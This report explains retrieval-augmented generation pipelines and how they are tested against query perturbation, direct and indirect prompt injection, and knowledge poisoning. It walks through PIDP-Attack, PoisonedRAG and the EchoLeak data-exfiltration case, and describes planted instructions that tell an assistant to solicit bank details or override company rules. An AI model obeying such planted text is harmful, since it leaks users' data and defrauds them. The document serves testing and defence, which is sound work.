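# Prompt perturbation and prompt injection as attacks on retrieval-augmented language models

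## How a retrieval-augmented model produces an answer

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up passages in a collection of documents before it answers a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, for a system that joined a searchable index of Wikipedia to a model that writes text. Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on what training left in its parameters, which excludes events after a certain date and private documents such as a firm's client files. Further training is expensive, and a customer who rents a closed model has no access to its parameters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, therefore describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters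 lack.

The arrangement also lets outsiders change the answer by altering the question or planting text in the documents the system searches. Altered or planted text passes through the same components as any other text, and a tester needs to know what each component does with it. In this report, the corpus is the document collection, the retriever is the component that searches it, and the generator is the language model that writes the answer.

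### Preparing the corpus

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides the procedure into two phases. The system indexes the documents before it receives any questions, then uses the index to answer each one.

Indexing starts with splitting documents into chunks, because whole documents are usually too long to retrieve. The software then indexes and retrieves each chunk separately. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million non-overlapping chunks of 100 words each. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares chunks of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The experiment discarded very short fragments and recorded whether the correct answer survived at each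 chunk size, because a retriever cannot recover an answer that splitting has destroyed.

Dividing a document into chunks of fixed length is fast and predictable, but it can split a thought between two chunks. Tang and colleagues describe alternatives that use a language model to find where the subject changes, or that process the whole document before dividing it so that each chunk's representation reflects the surrounding text. The choice matters to a tester because it determines which sentences stay together through the rest of the system.

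An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained two embedding models, one for questions and one for passages, each of which outputs 768 numbers. They trained the models to produce a higher score for a question and a passage that answers it than for the same question and passages that do not. Their example is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and a passage about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron. A keyword search has trouble connecting the two, but good embeddings put them near each other.

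The system computes the vectors once, stores them in an index built for fast search, and reuses them for every question. When someone adds a document, the system only has to embed that document's chunks before the document can turn up in answers.

### Ranking by similarity

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, with the same model or with a companion model trained for questions, and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

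cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The retriever then applies the top-k rule. It ranks the chunks by similarity and returns the k highest, where the developer sets k.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the question has the vector (1, 0). The corpus holds a correct passage A at (0.90, 0.44) and a wrong passage B at (0.60, 0.80). All three vectors have a length of about 1, so the denominator hardly matters:

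- cos(q, A) ≈ 1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.44 = 0.90
- cos(q, B) ≈ 1 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.60

With k set to 1, the retriever returns only A, so the generator never receives B. With k set to 2, the retriever returns both, so the generator receives a correct passage and a wrong one.

A ranks first because its vector is closer in direction to the question's vector, and whether A is correct has no effect on the ranking. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) calls embedding similarity a coarse proxy for relevance, and even a relevant chunk can be false. The plain top-k rule also has no minimum score, so it returns k chunks even if the corpus contains nothing useful. Whether a particular chunk is among them depends on what else is in the corpus.

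Some retrievers use only the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. Karpukhin and colleagues did so, and pointed out that the two measures are equal for vectors of length 1. For other vectors, they can produce different rankings. If B were twice as long, at (1.20, 1.60), its dot product with the question would be 1.20 and it would outrank A, though its cosine would still be 0.60. To reproduce a ranking, a tester has to know which measure the index uses and whether the software scaled the vectors to equal length first.

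Passages can also be ranked with BM25, an older formula that scores them by the words they share with the question. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage containing the answer among the first 20 results for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, where annotators wrote their questions with the passage in view and so reused its words, BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%. Many systems now run both and merge the two rankings, which Tang and colleagues consider a robust default. A passage's final position in such a system depends on more than its cosine similarity.

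### Reranking and trimming

The retriever is fast because it embeds the chunks in advance, without having seen the question. The price is precision. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second and slower model that reorders what the retriever found. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes a common type, the cross-encoder. In simplified notation its score is

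r(q, d) = f(q, d)

where f is a single neural network that takes the question q and the document d joined into one input. Each word of the question can affect how the network processes each word of the document. In the retriever, by contrast, the two texts meet only as finished vectors.

A cross-encoder scores a question and a chunk together, so it can't compute the score before the question arrives. Running it over millions of chunks for every question would take far too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for a small set of candidates, typically 20 to 100.

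Rerankers often shorten the list as well as reorder it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) keeps five of eight retrieved chunks in one configuration and three of five in another. A passage can therefore be in the retriever's top k and still not reach the generator. A reranker has more effect when its signal differs more from the retriever's. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reranking had little measurable effect, but the reranker used the cosine similarity of embeddings, as the retriever did, so it added little new information.

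Some developers add a compression step, in which another model extracts the relevant sentences from each chunk or summarises them. The generator then uses this edited text rather than the original wording in the corpus.

### Why the generator receives one stream of text

The system then combines the remaining passages with the question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat this as a separate stage, context assembly, between reranking and generation. Usually the system just pastes the text together. In the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the software filled a short template with an instruction to answer from the context, followed by five chunks and then the question, and sent it to GPT-5 as one prompt. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025)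 writes the general case as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, appends it and repeats. A developer can therefore give the model information by adding it to that sequence, without modifying the model. Tang and colleagues list other ways to supply evidence, such as encoding each passage separately or converting documents into changes to the model's weights, but several of these require access to the model's internals. Even the original RAG system, which handled passages separately, added them to the model's input. Lewis and colleagues concatenated the question with one passage at a time, ran the generator on each combination and combined the resulting probabilities.

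A programmer can send a database a command separately from the data it acts on, and the database engine will not execute the data, whatever they contain. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no such separation, since inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes the same problem in chatbots that search a knowledge base. The developer's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message form a single token stream, and no mechanism at run time separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

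Developers mark the parts of the prompt with delimiters around the retrieved passages or labels for the role of each block. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards these markers as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. The markers are themselves part of the model's input, and training can make a model more likely to respect them but can't guarantee that it will. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of injected instructions is impossible if a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation. The proof, if it holds, limits what developers can guarantee, but experiments are still needed to measure how often a given model follows an instruction in a retrieved passage.

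The retrieved passages do not wholly determine the answer. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that retrieval worked.

### Where outside text enters

Text from outside the developer's control enters at two points, the query and the corpus.

The retriever turns the user's query into a vector, and the generator receives it as text. Before retrieval, some systems rewrite the query, split it into parts, or have a model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that, on the theory that an answer resembles the wanted document more than a question does.

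Anyone who can write to the sources of a corpus can add text to it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions people who edit Wikipedia, people who publish web pages that a system later collects, and insiders with access to a company's private documents. Corpus text affects the ranking and, if it ranks high enough, becomes part of the prompt. Unlike a query, it stays in the system and can affect every later user whose question retrieves it. Attacks differ in where the attacker's text enters the system and in whether that text contains an instruction.

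In newer systems that Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Some simpler designs also search in rounds, using the text generated in one round as the query for the next. In both cases, a passage retrieved early can influence a later query that the user didn't type. To see what happened, a tester has to log every query the retriever received.

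### Recall, attack success rate and access

Two measurements correspond to the two halves of the pipeline. Recall at k is the share of queries for which a given passage is among the top k retrieved:

recall at k = (queries whose top k include the passage) / (all queries tested)

In the example above, which has a single query, recall at 1 is 100% for passage A and 0% for passage B, and recall at 2 is 100% for both. In an attack test, the passage to track is the planted one. Karpukhin and colleagues report a similar measure, top-k retrieval accuracy, which counts a question as a success if any of the k passages contains an answer. On Natural Questions, this accuracy was 78.4% at k = 20 and 85.4% at k = 100, so a retrieval figure is hard to interpret without its k.

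Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, under a stated scoring rule. Zou and colleagues choose a set of M target questions and a false answer for each, and compute

ASR = (target questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer) / M

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the scoring rule and the choice of trials. It also measures the whole pipeline at once, so a low ASR does not show whether the retriever missed the planted passage or the generator ignored it. Testers resolve this ambiguity by also reporting recall for the planted passage. Tang and colleagues make the corresponding criticism of ordinary RAG evaluation, where a score based only on final answers does not show whether the retriever failed to find the evidence or the generator failed to use it.

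Both figures also depend on what the attacker could access. In a white-box test, the attacker has access to the model's weights and to its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. In a black-box test, the attacker has only inputs and outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) draws a wider contrast in its definitions, which were written for predictive models such as classifiers. Its white-box attacker knows the full system, including the training data, while its black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

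A RAG system contains at least two models, and the attacker may have different access to each. For example, an operator can combine an embedding model that anyone can download with a generator that only its owner can inspect. Zou and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe access to the retriever alone. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, while their black-box attacker can neither see those parameters nor query the retriever. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the generator in either setting. Their black-box attacker therefore has less access than the term usually implies, and their white-box attacker has much less than under NIST's definition, so two published results with the same label may assume quite different attackers. A usable test report states the attacker's access separately for the retriever, the reranker if there is one, and the generator.

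## Deciding which attack is being tested

Besides the attacker's access, a tester describing a threat has to establish who writes the hostile text, where it enters the system and whether it contains an instruction. Four attacks differ on these points, and a system that resists one may be vulnerable to another.

Query perturbation is a small change to the user's question, accidental or deliberate, that adds no new instruction. In direct prompt injection, someone types instructions into the model's input to try to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in outside content that the system later reads on behalf of someone else. Knowledge poisoning, such as the PoisonedRAG attack by Zou and colleagues, also uses planted text, but the text contains false statements instead of instructions.

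| Attack | Author of the hostile text | Channel | Component it must fool | Usual victim | Contains an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query perturbation | The user, often by accident, or someone who can alter the user's query | Query | Retriever | The user | No |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Query | Generator | The operator | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can add content that the system reads | Corpus or other outside content | Retriever, then generator | Users whose questions retrieve the text, and the operator | Yes |
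| Knowledge poisoning | Anyone who can add content to the corpus | Corpus | Retriever, then generator | Users whose questions retrieve the text | No |

### One question under four attacks

Suppose a company's assistant searches the staff handbook, shared files and incoming mail. An employee asks how long she has to claim back a train fare. The travel policy allows 30 days, and the retriever normally returns that policy and the generator answers correctly.

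In the query perturbation case, she mistypes a word, or a browser extension adds a few words to her question. The altered question's vector is closer to the contractor policy, which allows 14 days. The generator reports that policy accurately, so her answer is wrong even though every document in the corpus is true.

In direct injection, the employee is the attacker. She has missed the deadline and adds a demand that the assistant ignore the company's rules and confirm her claim. The retriever may well return the right policy, but the attack works if the generator gives her demand priority over the developer's prompt, harming the company. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* lists two other forms of direct injection, in which the user assigns the model a new persona or asks it to reveal its hidden prompt.

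In one example of indirect injection, an outsider emails a company a document about travel expenses. One line in it tells any AI assistant to send the reader to an outside website and ask for their bank details. When an employee asks an innocent question, the retriever returns the chunk containing that line, and the generator follows the instruction.

A poisoned version of the same document would state that the deadline is 90 days, and the employee would wait too long and lose her money. A filter that looks for commands would miss the sentence because it contains only a false statement.

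Some planted text could belong to either of the last two cases. For example, a false notice that all claims now go through a new website is both a statement about company policy and a direction to the reader. A tester can classify it by what the generator has to do for the attack to work. It is knowledge poisoning if the generator only has to report the notice, and injection if the generator has to change its own behaviour, such as by asking for bank details.

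### How retrieval changes the attack

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone other than the user. They argued that a model processing untrusted retrieved text is like a computer running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

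Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can publish them on a web page and wait for a search to find it, send them by email, or trick a user into copying and pasting them. A short first instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Only some of these routes involve ranking documents. In one test, Bing Chat ran in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and processed the page the user had open, including text the user couldn't see. This test used an indirect injection but didn't test a retriever, because the user had already chosen the page.

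In a RAG system, the attacker doesn't need an account or any contact with the victim. *A Layered Security Framework* assumes an attacker who contributes through legitimate channels such as product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages.

Checks on user input offer no protection here. The employee's question about train fares is harmless, and a filter that examines only her message will correctly let it through. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text. Developers can screen that text too, but the check happens at a different point in the pipeline, and a tester has to confirm that it exists.

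Planted text also has to outrank other chunks before it reaches the prompt, whereas a user's input normally goes in directly. Suppose a planted document reaches the generator for 20 of 100 questions, and the generator follows its instruction in 10 of those 20 cases. The attack succeeds on 10% of the questions. A frozen-context test, in which the tester skips retrieval and places the document directly in the prompt, would give 50% for the same 20 questions. The 50% figure measures how the generator behaves once the document has arrived, not the risk to a typical user.

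A direct injection usually affects only the conversation in which someone types it, while one planted document can reach many users. How many it reaches depends on who has permission to read it as well as how highly the retriever ranks it. A page in a shared knowledge base can reach the whole company, but a message in one employee's mailbox should reach only that employee's assistant.

### EchoLeak

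The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats before it answers. Aim Labs, the research team of a security start-up, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and a fix was in place by 11 June, when the flaw became public (Willison, 2025).

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal material. The generator follows the instructions, finds sensitive information in its context and puts it in a web address within its answer. The employee's browser loads that address automatically, which sends the information to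 the attacker. The email also got past the classifier that Microsoft used to block injected instructions.

The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, though she did have to ask a question that retrieved it. Ravia explains that a short email occupies one point in the embedding space and lies close to few questions. Aim Labs therefore sent a long email on many workplace topics, expecting Copilot to divide it into chunks that would each match different questions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate, and Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used. The case shows that an outsider could get planted text through a complete commercial pipeline, but not how often an attack would succeed.

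It also shows how the attack differs from direct injection. Only employees could use Copilot, but an outsider could send an email.

In GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and NIST scored it at 7.5, but neither score measures how often the attack succeeds. Both rated the potential loss of confidentiality as high and agreed that the attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user. They disagreed on whether the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter data.

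There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. The record lists no known exploitation, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the "first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit" in a production system, but by "exploit" they must mean a working demonstration. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reports a similar claim from Aim Security, which sells protection against such attacks. But Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but its *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later command-injection flaw in Copilot that also allowed disclosure of information. Microsoft has since mitigated that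 flaw too.

### Who can alter someone else's query?

Indirect injection has a plausible attacker, because outsiders can email a company or publish pages that search engines index. The threat model for query perturbation is weaker, because the attacker must either be the user or be able to alter another person's query.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, suggest that an attacker could compromise a plugin, a proxy server or other software that handles requests on their way to the system. But an attacker in that position often has better options, because software that can rewrite a question can usually read it, and if the answer returns by the same route, the attacker can rewrite the answer without having to fool a retriever. A deliberate perturbation makes most sense where the attacker can affect only the outgoing text. In Greshake and colleagues' copy-and-paste route, for example,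 a website can add text to what a visitor copies from it and then pastes into a question. In agentic RAG, an attacker who can write to the corpus may also gain some control over the model's later queries.

If the user is the attacker, the wrong answer mostly harms the user. Altering the query becomes a security problem when it exposes documents the user should not see, or when other people rely on the answer. Otherwise, the result is better read as a measure of reliability, which still matters because people misspell and rephrase questions in ordinary use.

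### PIDP-Attack uses both channels

Wang and colleagues combine a change to the query with planted text. Their attacker picks a target question S and a false answer to it. In their example, S asks who directed *Inception*, and the false answer is Michael Bay. The attacker then plants n passages, each of which joins S to a paragraph bᵢ that supports the false answer:

pᵢ = S ‖ bᵢ

When a user asks any question q, the attacker intercepts it and appends a fixed suffix δ(S), which contains S and an instruction to answer S:

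q′ = q ‖ δ(S)

The suffix acts on both the retriever and the generator. Because it contains S, it moves the query's vector towards the planted passages, which also begin with S. Its instruction then pushes the generator to answer S and ignore what the user asked. Unlike the PoisonedRAG attacker, this attacker doesn't have to know q in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested eight language models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one passage) and MS MARCO (web search queries). They planted five passages and used an off-the-shelf embedding retriever to fetch the top five passages for each question. They counted a trial as a success if the false answer appeared in the response. Success rates ranged from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions, 97% to 100% on HotpotQA and 89% to 99% on MS MARCO. The average success rate was 98.1%, compared with 92.0% for PoisonedRAG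 in the same experiments.

That six-point gap doesn't show which attack is the greater threat, because the attackers have different powers and goals. The PoisonedRAG attacker knows the question and makes the system answer it wrongly without changing it, while the PIDP attacker controls every query and makes the system answer a different question. The employee who asked about her train fare would be told that Michael Bay directed *Inception*, and she would probably notice the error. Wang and colleagues also used only one fixed target question per dataset, so the results cover few targets.

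With five planted passages and k at 5, the retrieval score that Wang and colleagues report equals the share of retrieved passages that were planted. On MS MARCO, this score was 83.6% for PIDP-Attack and 88.4% for PoisonedRAG. PIDP-Attack still had the higher success rate with all eight models, so better retrieval can't explain its advantage. The instruction in the query probably contributed, and the difference in target questions may have too.

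Wang and colleagues also tested the altered queries on three of the models with a clean corpus, using a looser rule that counted any distinctive word from the target question as a success. Depending on the model, the success rate ranged from 2% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 0% to 98% on HotpotQA. Their summary table lists the average, 45.8%, beside strict success rates for other attacks, which makes the altered query alone look more effective than the evidence warrants.

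Two planted passages were enough for over 95% success on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while on MS MARCO success rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five. Retrieving more text could weaken the attack. For one model on MS MARCO, success fell from 97% at k = 5 to 82% at k = 10. The prompt had no added safeguards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some models outside their main table did worse under PIDP-Attack than under PoisonedRAG. Some safety-focused models refused almost every time.

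PIDP-Attack does not fit in one row of the table above because it combines planted passages, which are knowledge poisoning, with a suffix that puts an instruction in the query channel. The suffix resembles direct injection, except that the user didn't write it. A tester of such a combination needs results for each channel alone and for both together, since a defender may be able to close only one.

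### The same names for different attacks

Researchers do not use the terms "prompt perturbation" and "prompt injection" consistently. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues class GGPP as prompt injection and say it embeds adversarial instructions in the query, but when they discuss their experiments, they describe it as an optimized prefix that steers retrieval. A prefix that misdirects the retriever but contains no instructions for the generator is a query perturbation, and a defence that detects commands may have no effect on it.

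"Poisoning" is just as ambiguous. *A Layered Security Framework* treats "knowledge base poisoning" as a type of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker submits a document containing instructions for the model. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses corpus poisoning to mean planting documents that support a chosen false answer to each of a set of target questions. A defence could therefore work against the first kind of poisoning and fail against the second. *SeCon-RAG* defines prompt injection as instructions in user queries or retrieved content that hijack the model "without altering the underlying corpus". This definition is hard to apply to retrieved content, since somebody had to put the instructions into a document.

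In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use another classification, which separates data poisoning from "indirect attacks", in which outside data carry an injection or another payload aimed at the language model. They describe "adversarial attacks" as small perturbations, but place them in the system's inputs in one passage and in its data in another. The label could therefore cover either a misspelled question or a doctored document, and an attacker needs different access for each.

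The most reliable way to classify a published result is to find an example of the attacker's text, often in an appendix, and check whether it contains a command. The experimental set-up should then show whether the system had to retrieve that text or the tester put it directly into the prompt.

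## Measuring the effect of ordinary changes in wording

Most query perturbations come from ordinary users, not attackers. An employee claiming a train fare might type "whats the dedline for train reciepts" on her phone, while a colleague asks the same thing in a long, polite sentence. To measure how much such differences matter, a tester takes questions with known answers, writes several variants of each and compares the results with those for the original wording. Testing the retriever alone, the generator alone and then the whole system in this way helps to locate any fault.

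### Making variants that keep the meaning

Every variant must have the same correct answer as the original, or a wrong answer reveals nothing about sensitivity to wording.

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) used five kinds of change. For three of them, GPT-4o rewrote questions to make them more formal, make them more ambiguous or add redundant information. For the other two kinds, a program misspelled 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Each original question had five variants of each kind.

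Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, used GPT-4o-mini to make questions less formal, less readable or more polite. They also added typos and damaged the grammar by translating questions into Afrikaans and back. They kept only rewrites whose embeddings were close enough to those of the original questions and checked 250 questions by hand. About 95% of these still had the same answer.

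A filter that uses embedding similarity tends to discard the variants that move the query's vector furthest, so it may make retrievers look less sensitive to wording than they are. To produce their ambiguous questions, Perçin and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the wording unclear, for example by changing "rapper" to "artist", so an answer marked wrong may be a reasonable answer to the question as reworded. The annotators who checked translations for Cao and colleagues accepted up to two changed characters in a name, so some of the harm the paper attributes to grammar may come from misspelled names. In one translation, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey".

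### Testing the retriever alone

The tester runs each variant through the retriever and calculates recall at k. Perçin and colleagues tested two embedding models, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25, the keyword formula. Their questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The table gives some of their results for recall at 5, in per cent.

| Dataset and retriever | Original | More formal | Redundant | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
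|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

A more formal tone did the least harm in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and retriever. Misspelling a quarter of the words did the most harm in ten. In the other two, both using BM25 on BioASQ, adding redundant information did more harm. BM25 matches keywords, so any irrelevant word in the question can pull in irrelevant passages.

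Perçin and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that keyword retrievers withstand typos better than embedding models. With 25% typos on Natural Questions, recall fell by 19 percentage points for BM25, a keyword retriever, and by 30 for BGE, an embedding model. But BM25 started much lower and lost 52% of its original recall, compared with 47% for BGE. On BioASQ, BM25 lost more by either measure. A report should therefore give the original score along with the drop.

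Cao and colleagues report average relative drops in recall at 5 across four datasets of 19.6% for translation into Afrikaans and back, 18.5% for typos and 6.5% for politeness. The largest single drop was 40%, for Contriever on MS MARCO with informal wording, though in absolute terms recall only fell from 0.25 to about 0.15.

The two experiments changed tone in opposite directions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that tone hardly matters. The informal rewrites were also about 14 tokens longer on average, with additions such as "I'm kinda curious!", so they combined a change of tone with irrelevant words. Cao and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the drops, because the translated questions were slightly shorter than the originals and still did badly. However, the extra words may still have contributed to the drops for the informal rewrites, since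 the translations show only that a question can fail without getting longer.

A larger k recovers some of the loss. For typos, Contriever's relative drop shrank from 22% at k = 5 to 12% at k = 100, which suggests that many useful passages had only moved down the ranking. A reranker can move some of them back up. On PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and other entities, a cross-encoder improved recall by 16.6% for altered questions and 7.4% for originals.

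Searching with a model's hypothetical answer instead of the question was less reliable. Cao and colleagues found that it raised recall by 2.6% on average for most kinds of altered question, but lowered it by 11% for translated questions and 5.4% for unaltered ones.

### Testing the generator alone

Perçin and colleagues used two tests to isolate the generator from the retriever's influence. In the closed-book test, the generator received only the question and had to answer from its parameters. In the oracle test, it received the question and only the correct documents. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected text.

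The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Typos greatly reduced performance in the closed-book test, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct documents, especially at the 10% typo level. Ambiguity reduced performance in both tests. Redundant information had little effect on the general datasets but a severe effect on BioASQ. Closed-book results are therefore poor predictors of how a generator will behave in a RAG system, yet many robustness tests of language models use no documents.

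*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends the oracle test to damaged documents. Its benchmark contains 48,322 questions that software generated from company filings, economic surveys and housing-policy reports. The experiments tested nine generators on 6,000 of these questions. Each question had versions with character errors, word changes such as synonyms, altered grammar and added irrelevant information.

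The query robustness score averages over these versions while the correct document d stays in place:

query robustness = (1 / |Q′|) × Σ f(φ(q′, d), a)

Here Q′ is the set of altered questions, φ(q′, d) is the generator's answer to one of them, a is the correct answer, and f is 1 if the generator's answer passes and 0 if it fails. For a second score, the question stays the same and the document changes. One version of the document is the correct passage with the answer removed, another is the correct passage translated into a different language and back, and the rest are the top three passages from each of several real retrievers. A third score uses only those retrieved passages.

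The pass rule depends on whether the generator answers the question correctly without documents. If it does, it must still answer correctly with any passage. Otherwise, it must answer correctly when the passage contains the answer, and state that the information is missing when the passage does not.

| Generator | Query | Document | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
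| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

Altered documents were the weakest point for seven of the nine generators. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with passages from real retrievers, although Zeng and colleagues describe altered documents as the weakest point of every system. Larger models tended to score higher, with exceptions. Qwen3-14B had the highest overall score, which combines all the altered questions and documents, with 0.566 to Qwen3-32B's 0.557. Questions that required facts from several passages were generally harder than those that required one.

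The low document scores may partly reflect a conflict between the test's prompt and its pass rule. The prompt instructed generators to answer strictly from the supplied context and to return "no such info" if the question was unrelated to it. But the pass rule required a generator that could answer the question without the passage to give that answer even when the passage lacked it. A generator that followed the prompt could therefore fail.

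The query score measures accuracy on altered questions without subtracting accuracy on the originals, so GPT-4.1's 0.645 does not show how much the new wording reduced accuracy. Zeng and colleagues compared the distributions separately and found that altered questions had less effect than altered documents. Among the changes to questions, word-level changes were the most harmful. Since the correct document was always present, a system could score well even if its retriever failed on questions containing typos.

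*Typos that Broke the RAG's Back*, by Cho and colleagues (2024), was an earlier study of small errors in documents rather than questions.

### Testing the whole system

The end-to-end test runs each variant through retrieval and generation and scores the final answer. On Natural Questions, Perçin and colleagues found that final accuracy largely rose and fell with the retriever's recall. On BioASQ, ambiguous or redundant wording reduced the embedding retrievers' recall only slightly but made the final answers much worse.

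They then checked how well each module's sensitivity predicts the system's. For every altered question, they recorded the changes in recall, in the generator's result when tested alone, and in the final result. They calculated the correlation between these changes, where 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no linear relationship.

With BGE and a Llama generator on Natural Questions, the correlation between retriever and system was 0.27 to 0.40, depending on the kind of change, while the correlation between the oracle test and the system was at most 0.15. On BioASQ, the retriever was the better predictor for typos (0.21 and 0.23), and the oracle test was better for redundancy (0.35) and ambiguity (0.33). No correlation reached 0.5 for any combination of retriever and generator on these two datasets.

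Even the highest correlation, 0.47, means that one module's result accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the system's result. The correlations may be low partly because the scores are coarse, since an answer can only become right, become wrong or stay as it was. Module tests can still point to the likely source of a problem, but they can't replace an end-to-end test.

Cao and colleagues compared RAG systems with the same generators working without retrieval. On PopQA, altered wording reduced accuracy by 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without. Retrieval therefore adds a second place where unusual wording can cause an error, although the system may still give better answers with retrieval than without it. Larger generators helped with only some changes. As the Qwen 2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the accuracy loss from less readable questions on PopQA fell from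 22% to 16%, but the loss from translation stayed at about 33%.

The measured drop also depends on the scoring rule. Across all their experiments, Cao and colleagues found an average drop of 17% when a response only had to contain the correct answer and 41% when it had to match the answer exactly. Polite questions sometimes led to wordier responses, and an exact-match rule marks "The author is Stephen King" as wrong if the expected answer is "Stephen King".

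### Steady averages and changing answers

An average can also hide changes. Suppose a tester asks five questions in three wordings each, and the system always gives the same wrong answer to question 5:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
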